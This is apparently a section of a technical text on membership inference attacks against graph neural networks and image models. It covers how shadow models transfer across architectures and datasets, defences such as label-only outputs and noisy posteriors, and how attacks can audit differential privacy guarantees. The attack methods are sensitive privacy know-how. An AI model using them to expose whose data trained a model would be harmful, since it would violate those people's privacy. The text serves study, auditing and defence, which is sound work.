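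### An attacker who holds the whole graph

G-BASE's attacker has the whole graph, including every node's correct class, but doesn't know which nodes are members. In these experiments the attacker also knew the target's training settings. The next section covers a test with mismatched shadow models, where the attacker still had the full graph.

Lassila and colleagues compare the full graph to the pool of records that attackers can draw on in the ordinary membership inference game. The comparison works best when the graph is much larger than the training set, but in their experiments they trained the shadow models on half of the graph. The graph also gives attackers the exact connections around each member, which a pool of separate records does not.

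The argument that audits should err on the side of caution is stronger. A company testing its own model already has the training graph, the correct classes and the training settings, so it meets most of the assumption. It may still lack suitable non-members. The researcher with the COVID-19 network, for example, would need comparable data on people outside her study, including their connections to people in it.

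The assumption is much less realistic for an outsider. Friendships may be public, but few attackers would know the correct classes of a person's friends and their friends. An attacker using BASE or LiRA needs only the target person's features and class at the time of the query, although they still need a graph to train shadow models on. G-BASE's lead on PubMed is therefore better evidence of what an auditor could find than of what an outsider could.

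An attacker with more information also does not necessarily identify more members. An auditor who ran only G-BASE on Cora with 128 shadow models would find 19% of members at a 1% FPR and miss the larger leak that LiRA detects. Since all these attacks can share the same shadow models, an auditor has little reason to run only one.

The proof also takes λ to be the same whatever the attacker assumes about the other nodes, and the coin-flip version of G-BASE guesses each node's membership independently. This suits a trainer who chose the members at random. But snowball sampling, which Khosla notes is popular for building social-network graphs and for contact tracing, makes friends of members more likely to be members.

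An attacker could let λ depend on the neighbours' assumed memberships. If 80% of people in Farid's position were members, the prior odds would be 4 to 1, and the 0.64 from the example would become 0.87. Most of that increase would reflect how the researcher recruited people, not what the model learned from them. Yıldırım and Khosla note that when records are independent, an attack can succeed only through differences that training created. Connected nodes share neighbourhoods, so members and non-members may differ before training begins.

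## How attacks transfer when shadow and target models differ

An auditor can give the shadow models the same design, training settings and kind of data as the target. Lassila and colleagues did so in their main experiments, reasoning that the result is an upper bound on what a less informed attacker could achieve. An outsider usually has to guess, and can guess wrong about three things:

- *Architecture*, such as training GAT shadow models to attack a GCN, or using hidden layers of a different width.
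- *Training procedure*, such as the optimiser, the number of passes over the data or the size of the training set.
- *Data*, such as using a shadow dataset from another population or on another subject.

He et al. suspected that wrong guesses about the target model's architecture or training data would matter less for graphs than for other kinds of data. Most GNNs have two layers and follow one of a few designs, and real graphs share properties, such as a few nodes with very many neighbours. An attacker who wanted the exact architecture would first need a separate attack to steal it.

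### Why a shadow model need not be a copy

An attack classifier that receives sorted posteriors gets no information about what the classes mean, so it learns a rule about the shape of the output, for example that one very large probability with the rest near zero suggests a member. The same rule can hold for photographs, citations or hospital records. Salem and colleagues relied on this when they attacked models trained on one dataset with shadow models trained on another, even pairing newsgroup posts with photographs.

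For the rule to transfer, members must get more confident outputs than non-members in both models, and the confidence threshold that separates the two groups must be about the same. If the hospital stopped training sooner than the attacker did, as in the earlier example, the threshold shifts and the classifier labels almost every member a non-member. The attack's AUC could still be high, because a uniform shift in confidence doesn't change the order of the patients' scores. Accuracy, precision and recall are therefore stricter tests of transfer than AUC.

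Other differences between the shadow and target models also change the order. A model with more capacity can memorise more individual records, so a record that stands out in the shadow model may not stand out in the target. GNN designs also weight neighbours differently, so the same 2-hop query can produce a confident output from one GNN and an uncertain one from another.

LiRA and BASE are more sensitive than an attack classifier to differences between the shadow and target models, because they compare the target's output on a record with the shadow models' outputs on that same record. For most pairs of datasets, they also can't use shadow models trained on one to attack a target trained on the other. For example, a Cora paper has 1,433 features and a Citeseer paper has 3,703, so a GNN trained on Citeseer cannot take a Cora paper as input. An attack classifier can transfer between datasets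 because it takes only posteriors as input, but it finds few members when the false positive rate must be low.

### Shadow models with another architecture

He et al. attacked GraphSAGE targets with three kinds of shadow model. The table gives the combined attack's accuracy with matching shadow models, and the change in percentage points with the other two kinds.

| Data | Accuracy with GraphSAGE shadow | Change with GIN shadow | Change with GAT shadow |
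|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.7% | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Citeseer | 80.1% | −0.3 | −4.1 |
| Cora-full | 76.7% | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Lastfm | 68.7% | −0.4 | +0.1 |

GIN shadow models reduce the attack's accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every dataset. GAT shadow models reduce it by 2.5 to 5 points on the three citation networks but don't reduce it on Lastfm. The 5-point drop on Cora-full is about 500 of the 9,900 nodes in the test, far too many to be due to chance. The 0.8-point drop with GIN on Cora is about 11 nodes and could easily be due to chance.

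These figures are accuracies, which depend on the attack's cut-off as well as its ranking, so both transferred. But the experiment made this easy by giving the shadow models the same number of layers and hidden neurons as the target, the same dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training to reduce overfitting), the same optimiser and learning rate, and the same 200 passes over the data. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture is unlikely to know all of these settings.

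GIN may have been the better stand-in because both it and GraphSAGE treat a node's own features differently from its neighbours', whereas GAT mixes them in one weighted average. Olatunji and colleagues found results that fit this idea when they used GCN and SGC (simplified GCN), which also mix a node's features with its neighbours', as shadow models for other designs. On Cora and Citeseer, both worked about as well as a matching shadow model, except against GraphSAGE, where the attack became significantly weaker.

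On Flickr and Reddit, GCN shadow models did about as well as shadow models that matched the target, while SGC shadow models greatly reduced the attack's precision when edges connected members to non-members. SGC differs from GCN only in leaving out the non-linear function between layers. Olatunji and colleagues concluded that a GCN shadow model is enough for a successful attack whatever the target's architecture, and that SGC is a poor general-purpose substitute.

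Mismatched shadow models did better than matching ones in one case, GAT targets on PubMed, where SGC shadows gave higher precision and recall than GAT shadows. If GATs leak little on PubMed, the outputs of a GAT shadow model contain few clear examples of how members differ from non-members, and the attack classifier learns mostly noise. The classifier can learn the right rule more easily from a shadow model that leaks more, even if that model exaggerates the difference.

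Olatunji et al. tested shadow models with 64, 128 and 256 hidden neurons and found that attacks generally improved with size, which they attribute to larger models' capacity to store details of their training data. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the target's size should choose the size that best fits the shadow training data. He et al. used GraphSAGE shadow models with 16 to 128 hidden neurons to attack a GAT with 32, and attack accuracy stayed fairly stable. Because the shadow and target architectures differed throughout, this test shows only that a difference in width adds little to the effect of a difference in architecture.

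The five designs (GCN, SGC, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN) can form 20 mismatched pairs of shadow and target, and these experiments, together with one by Lassila and colleagues described below, cover only about half of them. None of the experiments tested an attack on a GIN using shadow models of another design. All the GNNs had two layers, so the results don't cover shadow models whose depth differs from the target's.

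Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA works best on image models when the shadow models have the target's architecture, but is only slightly weaker when the architecture is similar. Du and colleagues tested their imitative attack on CIFAR-100 using imitative models with different architectures from the target's, and it also became only slightly weaker. They attribute this to the training method, which teaches an imitative model to reproduce the target's outputs and so to behave like the target even if its internal structure is different. Ordinary shadow models are not trained to do this, so the result does not show that they would transfer equally well.

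### Which architectures leak most

The target's own design can matter more than the shadow model's. He and colleagues attacked three designs with matching shadow models and obtained these accuracies:

| Data | GraphSAGE, 0-hop | GIN, 0-hop | GAT, 0-hop | GraphSAGE, 2-hop | GIN, 2-hop | GAT, 2-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.671 | 0.601 | 0.662 |
| Citeseer | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.700 | 0.647 | 0.691 |
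| Cora-full | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.639 |
| Lastfm | 0.686 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.586 | 0.602 |

With 0-hop queries, the architectures leaked similar amounts, and none leaked most on every dataset. With 2-hop queries, GraphSAGE leaked most and GIN least on all four datasets. GIN may leak least because it sums the representations of a node's neighbours. When a query includes the non-members around a node, the node has about twice as many neighbours as it had in training, and the sum grows accordingly. GraphSAGE takes an average, which stays on the same scale. A GIN's outputs in a 2-hop query may therefore be unlike those it produced in training, for both members and non-members.

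Olatunji and colleagues ranked the designs differently, finding GCN the most vulnerable and GAT the most robust, though the size of the difference depended on the graph. The attack performed 9% worse on GAT than on GCN with Cora, and 32% worse with Flickr. On Citeseer, where nodes have very few neighbours, all the designs were about equally vulnerable. They attribute GAT's robustness to the edge weights it learns to help predict classes, which lead the model to encode a distorted version of the graph, while GCN and SGC encode the graph as it is.

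Olatunji and colleagues also found GraphSAGE fairly robust on large graphs, whereas it leaked the most in He and colleagues' 2-hop attacks and in most of Khosla's comparisons. Sampling may explain part of the disagreement. Olatunji and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on random samples of each node's neighbours, and the attack's AUC fell when they sampled 5 neighbours in each of the two layers instead of 25 in one and 10 in the other. The version that He and colleagues describe averages over all the neighbours. Models called GraphSAGE therefore carry different privacy risks, so ranking designs by name can mislead.

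The accuracy gap predicts such rankings poorly for image models. Du and colleagues attacked four common image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The last two columns give the share of members that attackers found at a 0.1% false positive rate when they could not train on the records under test.

| Target design | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new pictures | Offline LiRA | Imitative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
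| ResNet50 | 99.4% | 68.9% | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| VGG16 | 99.6% | 72.3% | 6.8% | 19.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% | 71.5% | 15.2% | 21.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 100.0% | 72.4% | 15.3% | 23.6% |

ResNet50 had the widest gap between training and test accuracy, but both attacks found the fewest members in it. Offline LiRA found more than five times as many members in MobileNetV2 as in ResNet50. An auditor who tests one design and then deploys another should repeat the audit, even if the second design has a smaller accuracy gap.

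### Shadow models trained in another way

Olatunji and colleagues compared two ways of training a shadow GNN. In one, the attacker queries the target about every node in the shadow training set and trains the shadow model to reproduce the posteriors. In the other, the attacker trains the shadow model on the nodes' correct classes and doesn't query the target until the attack itself. The results differed by no more than about 0.02, so copying the target's outputs seemed to give the attacker no advantage.

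Du and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on images. They ran their attack on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of training:

| How the attacker trains the models | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shadow training | 1.46% | 59.57% |
| Standard copying of the target's outputs | 2.46% | 60.08% |
| Imitative training | 3.42% | 61.08% |

Standard copying found two-thirds more members than ordinary training at the strict false positive rate, but raised accuracy by only half a point. The averages that Olatunji and colleagues compared would not have shown a gain like this. Their attack also applied the same rule to every node, so matching the target model more closely on individual nodes would have helped less.

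Lassila and colleagues ran the most demanding test on graphs. They trained the target, a GCN, on 35% of Cora's nodes, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum as the optimiser. The attacker trained GAT shadow models on 50% of the nodes with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The online attacks used eight shadow models and the offline attacks used four.

Every attack's AUC was at least 10 percentage points lower than in the earlier results for GCNs on Cora. LiRA's fell from 0.82 to roughly 0.62, and at low false positive rates LiRA did worse than the simple attack classifiers. BASE, G-BASE and RMIA declined less, and offline BASE found the most members at low false positive rates.

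This loss looks much worse than the few points lost in He and colleagues' architecture tests, but the optimiser and the size of the training set changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much of it is due to architecture. The smaller training set also made the target's graph sparser. A Cora paper has 3.9 neighbours on average, so a member would keep about 1.4 of them in the target's training graph and about 2 in a shadow model's.

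The target also differed from the one in the matched experiment, and might have leaked less to any attacker. The right baseline would be an attack on this target using GCN shadow models trained on 35% of the nodes with the target's optimiser. Changing one setting at a time from there would show which mismatch weakens the attack.

LiRA's larger loss probably comes from the bell curves it fits to the shadow models' logits. Suppose another patient's case is as typical as David's, and the shadow models' logits average 3.0 if they trained on the patient and 2.8 if they did not. The logits vary little within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The patient is a non-member, and a well-matched target would give a logit near 2.8 and a likelihood ratio of about 0.14, which favours non-membership. But if the target is slightly more confident about everyone than the shadow models are, and gives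 3.8, the ratio rises to more than 60 million, which wrongly favours membership.

BASE compares the target's probability, now 0.98, with the shadow models' average of about 0.95, without estimating the variation, and gives a score of 0.51. With only four values for each curve, LiRA will sometimes estimate a very small standard deviation by chance, and a mismatch can then push ordinary non-members to the top of its list. BASE can still be wrong when a mismatch affects records like Carla's, where the target's probability can change more.

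There is a way to check for this sort of problem. Du and colleagues measured how well shadow models imitate a target by calculating, for each record,

*r* = (target's score − shadow models' mean) / shadow models' standard deviation.

They did this separately for members, using in models, and for non-members, using out models. If the shadow models behave like the target, the values of *r* should follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Carla's *r* would be (2.97 − 2.5)/1.0 = 0.47, which is unremarkable. In an experiment with 256 models of each kind on CIFAR-100, the values from ordinary shadow models deviated visibly from this curve, while those from imitative models followed it closely. On average, the target's scores were 1.5 times as likely under the imitative models as under ordinary ones for members, and 1.9 times as likely for non-members.

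An outside attacker has no known members to run this check on, but usually has plenty of records that are almost certainly non-members. If the target's outputs on those records are consistently higher or lower than the out models', the attacker can tell that the shadow models don't match the target and try other training settings. Checking non-members can't show whether the shadow models memorise their members as strongly as the target does.

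### Shadow data from elsewhere

In the membership game, the attacker draws records from the same population as the trainer. In practice, someone attacking a hospital's model might have records only from another country.

The attack is normally harder when the shadow data differs from the target's data. However, it can look easier than it is if the target's members differ from the non-members used in the test. If all the members were Cora papers and all the non-members were Citeseer papers, an attack could succeed by telling the two collections apart, without detecting any effect of training. In the experiments below, the researchers avoided this problem by choosing members and non-members at random from the same collection and changing only the attacker's data.

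He et al. tested every pairing of shadow and target data from their four datasets, with GraphSAGE for both models. The table shows the combined attack's accuracy when the shadow and target data came from the same dataset, and the change in percentage points when the shadow data came from another dataset.

| Target data | Accuracy with matching data | Change with Cora | Change with Citeseer | Change with Cora-full | Change with Lastfm |
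|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.7% | – | +0.8 | −5.2 | −2.4 |
| Citeseer | 80.1% | −1.0 | – | −3.7 | −2.8 |
| Cora-full | 76.7% | −4.6 | −3.1 | – | −6.2 |
| Lastfm | 68.7% | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.4 | – |

Training the shadow model on a different dataset from the target's lowered attack accuracy by 2.6 points on average. The largest drop was 6.2 points, when the attacker used Lastfm, a social network, to attack a model trained on Cora-full, a citation network. In three cases a different dataset worked slightly better than the target's own, but each gain was less than a point and could be chance. The choice of target made a bigger difference than the choice of shadow data, as even the best attack on Lastfm (69.6%) was less accurate than the worst attack on Cora (71.5%).

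He and colleagues also examined two combined classifiers that they used against the Cora model, one trained with Cora as the shadow data and one with Citeseer. They projected each classifier's internal representations of 100 random members and 100 random non-members into two dimensions. Members and non-members formed easily separable groups in both cases.

Similar subject matter did not help much. Cora-full was the worst shadow dataset for attacking all three other targets, including Cora, even though it is an extended version of Cora. The number of classes may be the reason. Cora-full has 70 classes, while Cora has 7, Citeseer 6 and Lastfm 18. A model that spreads its probability over 70 classes tends to be less confident, so an attack classifier trained on its outputs may set its cut-off too low for a model with 7 classes and label too many non-members as members. A cut-off that is too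 high would explain why attacks on Cora-full also weakened the most when the shadow data came from a different dataset.

Citeseer was a good substitute throughout. It has about as few classes as Cora, and its GraphSAGE model was also heavily overfitted, so members and non-members differed clearly enough for an attack classifier to learn from. An attacker with no suitable data might do better with a dataset that has a similar number of classes and a strong membership signal than with one on the same topic.

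Olatunji and colleagues tested one pair of datasets, with Cora as the target data and Citeseer as the shadow data. Because the two have different numbers of classes, they kept only the largest posteriors from each model, up to the smaller number of classes, and sorted them. Precision rose for GCN and GAT and did not fall for GraphSAGE or SGC. Recall fell by 13% for GCN and by 16% for GAT and SGC, and stayed the same for GraphSAGE. They concluded that an attacker can use shadow data that doesn't match the target data "with minimal loss in attack performance".

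Whether the loss was minimal depends on how precision and recall were calculated. For the GAT, precision rose by 8% to 0.723 while recall fell by 16% to 0.552. On the usual definitions, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy was about 67% both before and after. The attack had become stricter, classifying fewer members and fewer non-members as members, as we would expect if Citeseer produced a higher cut-off.

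But the reported precision and recall may be averages of separate values for members and non-members. Elsewhere in the paper, attacks with an AUC of 0.500 have a recall of exactly 0.500 and a precision as low as 0.176. Such averages would produce this pattern if the attack gave every node the same answer. If the figures are averages, a recall of 0.552 means that the attack lost most of its advantage over guessing, which fell from about 0.31 to 0.10. An AUC for the mismatched attack would show whether only the cut-off moved.

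Attacks that judge each record separately need shadow data in the same format as the target's, so researchers usually test them with a milder mismatch. Du and colleagues trained the target on CIFAR-10 and the imitative models on the ImageNet images in CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10. This mismatch noticeably weakened the attack, as earlier studies had found for LiRA, RMIA and the proxy attack.

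The imitative attack uses the attacker's data both to copy the target's behaviour on non-members and to find similar records that can stand in for the one under test. Du and colleagues suggest that the errors from these two steps add up when the attacker's data differ from the target's. The TPR at a 0.1% FPR fell the most, while accuracy changed little. The cross-dataset tests on graphs measured accuracy, precision and recall but not the TPR at a low FPR, so they could have missed a similar drop.

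## Defences and what attack results can certify

A trainer can't count on attackers having poor shadow models, since attacks often work even when the shadow model's architecture or data differs from the target's. Most defences change what the attacker can see, by limiting the model's outputs or altering the graph used in training or in queries. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can influence the model.

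### Returning only the label

The simplest defence is to return the predicted class without probabilities. He et al. tested this against their combined attack, after retraining the attack classifier on the predicted classes from 0-hop and 2-hop queries. Against a GraphSAGE model trained on Cora-full, the attack's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 53.7%. The model classifies as well as before, but users can no longer see how confident it is. For example, a doctor who is told only "responds" can't tell whether the probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

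The attacker in this test did not use the nodes' correct classes. An attacker who knows them can call every correctly classified node a member, even when the probabilities are hidden. Given the 26-point accuracy gap reported earlier for GraphSAGE on Citeseer, this rule would be right about 63% of the time.

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks*, Conti, Picek and colleagues (2022) built a stronger attack on the same idea. It measures whether the model's prediction for a node stays correct when the attacker alters the query slightly, as it should if the model has memorised that node.

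1. Train a shadow GNN whose members are known.
2. Query it about a node alone, replacing a varying share of the node's features with the largest or smallest possible value. Record whether each predicted class is correct.
3. Query it about the node with its direct neighbours, removing the edges one at a time and altering the features in the same way. Record how often the predictions for the node and its neighbours are correct.
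4. Train an attack classifier on these records, together with the node's correct class and its number of neighbours.
5. Repeat the queries on the target and give the results to the classifier.

The label-only attack was between 55.7% and 61.3% accurate across four GNN designs and four citation networks, and at a 1% FPR it found between 2.6% and 6.5% of members. In 13 of the 16 cases, it was more accurate than all four of the posterior-based attacks that Conti and colleagues also ran, which included the 0-hop, 2-hop and combined attacks. Against a GCN on PubMed, for example, it was 59.6% accurate, while the others stayed below 51%.

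Labels can't contain more information than posteriors, because anyone with the posteriors can work out the label from them. The label-only attacker did better by sending many more queries and by knowing the correct classes of the node and its neighbours. A posterior-based attacker with the same advantages should do at least as well. Where the older attacks worked, hiding the posteriors helped the defender. Against a GCN on Cora_ML, a version of Cora, the 0-hop attack found 15.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 6.5% for the label-only attack.

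Conti and colleagues then tried four common ways to reduce overfitting, alone and in every combination, on a GCN trained on Cora_ML. Nine of the 15 combinations made the attack slightly more accurate than its original 59.6%. The best combination was dropout, strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and a design that passes every layer's output to the last layer. It lowered the attack's accuracy to 49.7%, no better than guessing. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, raised it to 61.3%.

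The strong weight decay may have shrunk the parameters so far that the model made nearly the same prediction for every node, which would protect members by making the model useless. Rescaling would undo that. The defended models' accuracy would show whether they were still useful, but the comparison includes only the attack's accuracy.

### Random edges in training

He et al. also tried adding random edges to the training graph. The model then combines each node with many unrelated ones, so it can memorise less about the node itself.

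The defence needed many added edges. With 20 times as many random edges as real ones, the combined attack's accuracy on Citeseer fell from 80.1% to 66.0%. After the four-way division of the graph, a Citeseer paper had about 0.7 real neighbours on average, so this gave it roughly 14 random ones. On Lastfm, the same number of added edges reduced the attack's accuracy from 68.7% to 58.4%, which removed more than half of its advantage over guessing, but they also reduced the model's own accuracy from 81.9% to 73.3%.

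The attacker trained the shadow model on a graph without random edges, so part of the drop may come from the mismatch between the two models. An attacker who suspected the defence could add random edges to the shadow graph as well.

### Noisy posteriors and missing neighbours

Olatunji and colleagues wanted defences that did not change the predicted classes. In the first, the operator adds random noise to the posteriors before returning them. Separate noise for each class can easily change which class has the highest posterior, so they used *binned* noise. The operator shuffles the classes, divides them into a few groups, and draws one random number per group from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

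Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for the three classes. The first and third classes fall into one group and the second into another. The operator adds a random number to the scores in each group, here −0.15 for the first group and +0.10 for the second, and returns 0.75, 0.17 and −0.12. The top class is still "responds", and the scores of the first and third classes still differ by 0.87.

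In the second defence, the operator discards most of the neighbours in each query instead of altering the outputs. The operator keeps *k* of the node's direct neighbours, chosen at random, and whatever lies beyond them. Olatunji and colleagues tried values of *k* from 0 to 3, and smaller values protected members better.

The table gives the attack's AUC against both defences on GCNs, when the defence changed none of the predicted classes and when it changed 10% of them. "Plain noise" means separate noise for each class. A dash means the defence never changed as many as 10%.

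| Data | Plain noise, 0% | Binned noise, 0% | Fewer neighbours, 0% | Plain noise, 10% | Binned noise, 10% | Fewer neighbours, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| Citeseer | 0.880 | 0.846 | 0.795 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.758 |
| PubMed | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.568 | 0.653 | 0.556 | 0.537 |
| Flickr | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.785 | 0.680 | – |
| Reddit | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.500 | 0.655 | 0.620 | – |

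Binned noise did better than plain noise throughout. Discarding neighbours looks best on Flickr and Reddit, where nodes have many neighbours, because the attack then did no better than guessing and no predictions changed.

Those two results are weaker evidence for the defence than they seem. The attack's precision and recall on both datasets fit the pattern described earlier, in which the attack classifier gives every node the same answer. If that happened here, the defence moved the outputs past the classifier's cut-off, but members might still get different outputs from non-members.

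### Attackers who adapt

Olatunji and colleagues do not describe an attacker who retrained the attack classifier on defended outputs. Such an attacker could apply the same defence to the shadow model, which takes almost no effort, and learn a new cut-off.

If the operator draws new noise for every query, an attacker can also send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth. The operator could store the noise and return the same answer each time, but the attacker could then vary the query slightly to get new noise.

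When *k* is 0, discarding neighbours turns every query into a 0-hop query, which was the more revealing kind in He and colleagues' experiments.

Yıldırım and Khosla came closer to a proper test when they repeated the 2026 per-node experiment described earlier, this time with noise in the model's last layer. Each model was the target in turn, with the others as shadow models, so the test could account for the defence. The table gives the estimated highest odds of membership for any node, for models trained on a random quarter of Cora. Before the attack, the odds were 1 to 3.

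| Design and query | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, all edges | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| GCN, no edges | 2,200 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| GAT, all edges | 1,600 to 1 | 67 to 1 |
| GAT, no edges | 7 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

The noise helped in every case, but at odds of 74 to 1 the attacker can still be almost 99% sure about the most exposed node. Olatunji and colleagues tested their defence on GCNs, the design that leaked more here when edges were removed. The results don't show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

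### Differential privacy

The defences above come with no guarantee, so each one may fail against the next attack. *Differential privacy* gives a guarantee that covers all attacks, including ones nobody has invented. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, use the following definition. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one record, and any set *R* of possible models,

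Pr(*A*(*S*) is in *R*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*A*(*S*′) is in *R*) + δ.

Training has to be random because the definition limits how much swapping one record for another can change the chance of ending up with any particular kind of model. A small ε means a small change. The second number, δ, allows a small chance of failure, and trainers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in a few lines. Let *R* be the models for which an attacker would say "member" about Carla, let *S* include her record, and let *S*′ have another record in its place. The two probabilities are then the attack's TPR and FPR, so

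TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The same argument for the answer "non-member", with the training sets reversed, gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

Adding the two and rearranging gives

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries and colleagues proved this limit on membership advantage, which is tighter than earlier ones. Yeom and colleagues had proved a limit of e^ε − 1, which is uninformative once ε is above about 0.69 because it then exceeds 1. The new limit holds even if the attacker knows every training record except one and has only two candidates for the last. The table shows the largest advantage it allows when δ is 0.

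| ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

An ε of 1 is a strong guarantee against an attacker who needs few false positives, though it looks weak when judged by advantage. At an ε of 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Trainers have used such values anyway because known attacks did poorly against the resulting models.

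At each training step, the usual method for neural networks caps the size of each record's gradient, which is the adjustment to the parameters based on that record, and then adds random noise to the average. No single record can then move the parameters far, and the noise hides the small change it does make.

In a GNN, capping each node's gradient isn't enough, because a node's features also enter the predictions for its neighbours. If everyone has ten friends, changing one person can alter the gradients for up to 101 people in a two-layer model. The trainer must add much more noise or limit how many neighbours each node can have. Khosla divides the private methods for GNNs into three groups:

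- *Gradient perturbation* adapts the method above to graphs.
- *Aggregation perturbation* adds noise to the totals that the GNN computes over each node's neighbours. With enough noise on the total for Farid's friends, nobody could tell whether Ella's 8 hours were part of it.
- *Distillation* keeps the model trained on the private graph secret. The trainer uses it to produce noisy labels for public data, and releases a second model trained on those.

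What a differential privacy guarantee protects in a graph depends on what counts as one record. A guarantee that covers the removal of a single edge protects a relationship between two people, such as a friendship, but sets no useful limit on how well an attacker can infer whether a person was in the training data. Protecting membership requires a guarantee that covers the removal of a node together with all its edges.

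Some systems apply the noise earlier. Zhang and colleagues explain that in *local* differential privacy, noise is added to each person's data before it reaches the party that analyses it, so people don't have to trust the trainer.

### Using attacks to audit a guarantee

Programmers make mistakes, and a faulty implementation may leak more than its stated ε allows. An auditor can check by running an attack and turning the first inequality around:

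ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose a company claims an ε of 1, and an auditor's attack correctly identifies 50 of 1,000 members but misclassifies 1 of 1,000 non-members as a member. Ignoring δ, the ratio of TPR to FPR is 50, so ε appears to be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. But one false positive is very little evidence for estimating the FPR. With a 95% confidence limit on each rate, the TPR could be as low as 3.9% and the FPR as high as 0.47%, which lowers the bound on ε to 2.1. The company's claim is still false, provided that the tests were independent.

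This audit works because the attack's false positive rate is low. An attack with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 20% has a much larger advantage, but its ratio of TPR to FPR is only 2. It would show only that ε is at least 0.69, which would not refute the company's claim.

An audit can therefore disprove a guarantee but never confirm one, because an attack may fail only because it is weak. Humphries and colleagues describe a tool that tests known attacks to help trainers choose an ε that keeps more accuracy. A trainer who does this gives up the protection against unknown attacks, which was the main reason to use differential privacy.

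### When the choice of nodes reveals the members

Khosla argues that this kind of audit can go wrong on graphs even if the auditor makes no mistakes. The argument depends on *exchangeability*. A list of members and one non-member is exchangeable if swapping the non-member with any member gives an equally likely list. In that case, nobody can tell from the data alone who was a member, so a successful attack must use information from the model.

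For a GNN, each entry in the list is a node together with its neighbourhood in the training graph. Take the chain Ella–Farid–Grace, and suppose the researcher trains on two of the three people, chosen at random. There are three equally likely results:

| Training set | Members' neighbourhoods | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Ella, Farid | Ella with Farid, Farid with Ella | Grace |
| Farid, Grace | Farid with Grace, Grace with Farid | Ella |
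| Ella, Grace | Ella alone, Grace alone | Farid |

If we swap Farid with Grace in the first row and leave Ella's entry as it is, her entry still has Farid as a neighbour in the training graph, but Farid is now the non-member. The swapped list matches none of the three rows, so its probability is zero. The original list has a probability of one in three, so the list isn't exchangeable.

Khosla's proof makes the same swap in a general graph and shows that the training graph the researcher drew could not produce the swapped list. Strictly, the conclusion also requires that no other draw could produce it. In the chain, we can check all three draws, and none of them produces the swapped list.

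The audit can still be correct without exchangeability. Suppose the researcher's method guarantees differential privacy for swapping one person and all their edges, and the attacker has the full chain and the model but no information about the draw. If Ella was a member, the training set was Ella and Farid or Ella and Grace. If she wasn't, it was Farid and Grace. Each of the first two sets differs from the third by swapping one person, so the guarantee applies to both comparisons and therefore to their average. This means the limit on the TPR holds for Ella, and the same reasoning works for any graph when the trainer picks a fixed number of nodes uniformly at random.

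Under random selection, the audit fails only if the attacker learns about the draw from a source other than the model. Queries that use the training edges would be such a source, because the number of neighbours can then reveal membership, as in Khosla's small samples of Cora.

Snowball sampling causes a more serious problem. Suppose the researcher picks one of the three people at random and then adds one of that person's friends. Farid is always a member, because starting from Ella or Grace leads to him. Ella and Grace each have a 50% chance of being members.

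An attacker who knows this procedure can say "member" for Farid and "non-member" for the others without looking at the model. Farid accounts for half of all members and none of the non-members, so the attack has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0%. The audit formula would give an infinite ε, even if the researcher had released random numbers instead of the model.

An auditor who controls the training can avoid this. After sampling, the auditor picks a group of test nodes, flips a fair coin for each, and leaves those that come up tails out of training, along with their edges. If the queries don't reveal the coin flips, any success beyond chance in guessing them has to come from the model. This measures only what training leaks, so the auditor still has to assess separately what the sampling reveals.

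### Records that depend on one another

The way training data is sampled can also make a model reveal more about membership than you would expect from ε. Suppose a trainer picks one of two schools and trains a model on the records of 500 of its pupils. The model will probably work better on pupils from that school, and an attacker who notices this learns something about whether each pupil at either school was in the training data.

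Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one pupil's record. Changing the school replaces all 500 records, so a guarantee with an ε of 0.1 for one record weakens to an ε of 50, which is no meaningful guarantee. Humphries and colleagues make the same point about ordinary data, where the protection can weaken in proportion to the size of the training set. They stress that this is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, which does not limit what an attacker can learn from related records.

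The experiments used six real datasets and standard black-box attacks that had no information about how the records were related. When a clustering algorithm put similar records on the same side of the split between members and non-members, attacks could identify members perfectly, even against models trained with differential privacy. When the training set was skewed by gender or education, attacks generally improved as the skew grew. In more natural tests, the members came from one hospital or health region and the non-members from elsewhere, or two groups of researchers had prepared the members and non-members from the same US census. Attacks did significantly better in all these tests than when members and non-members came from the same population.

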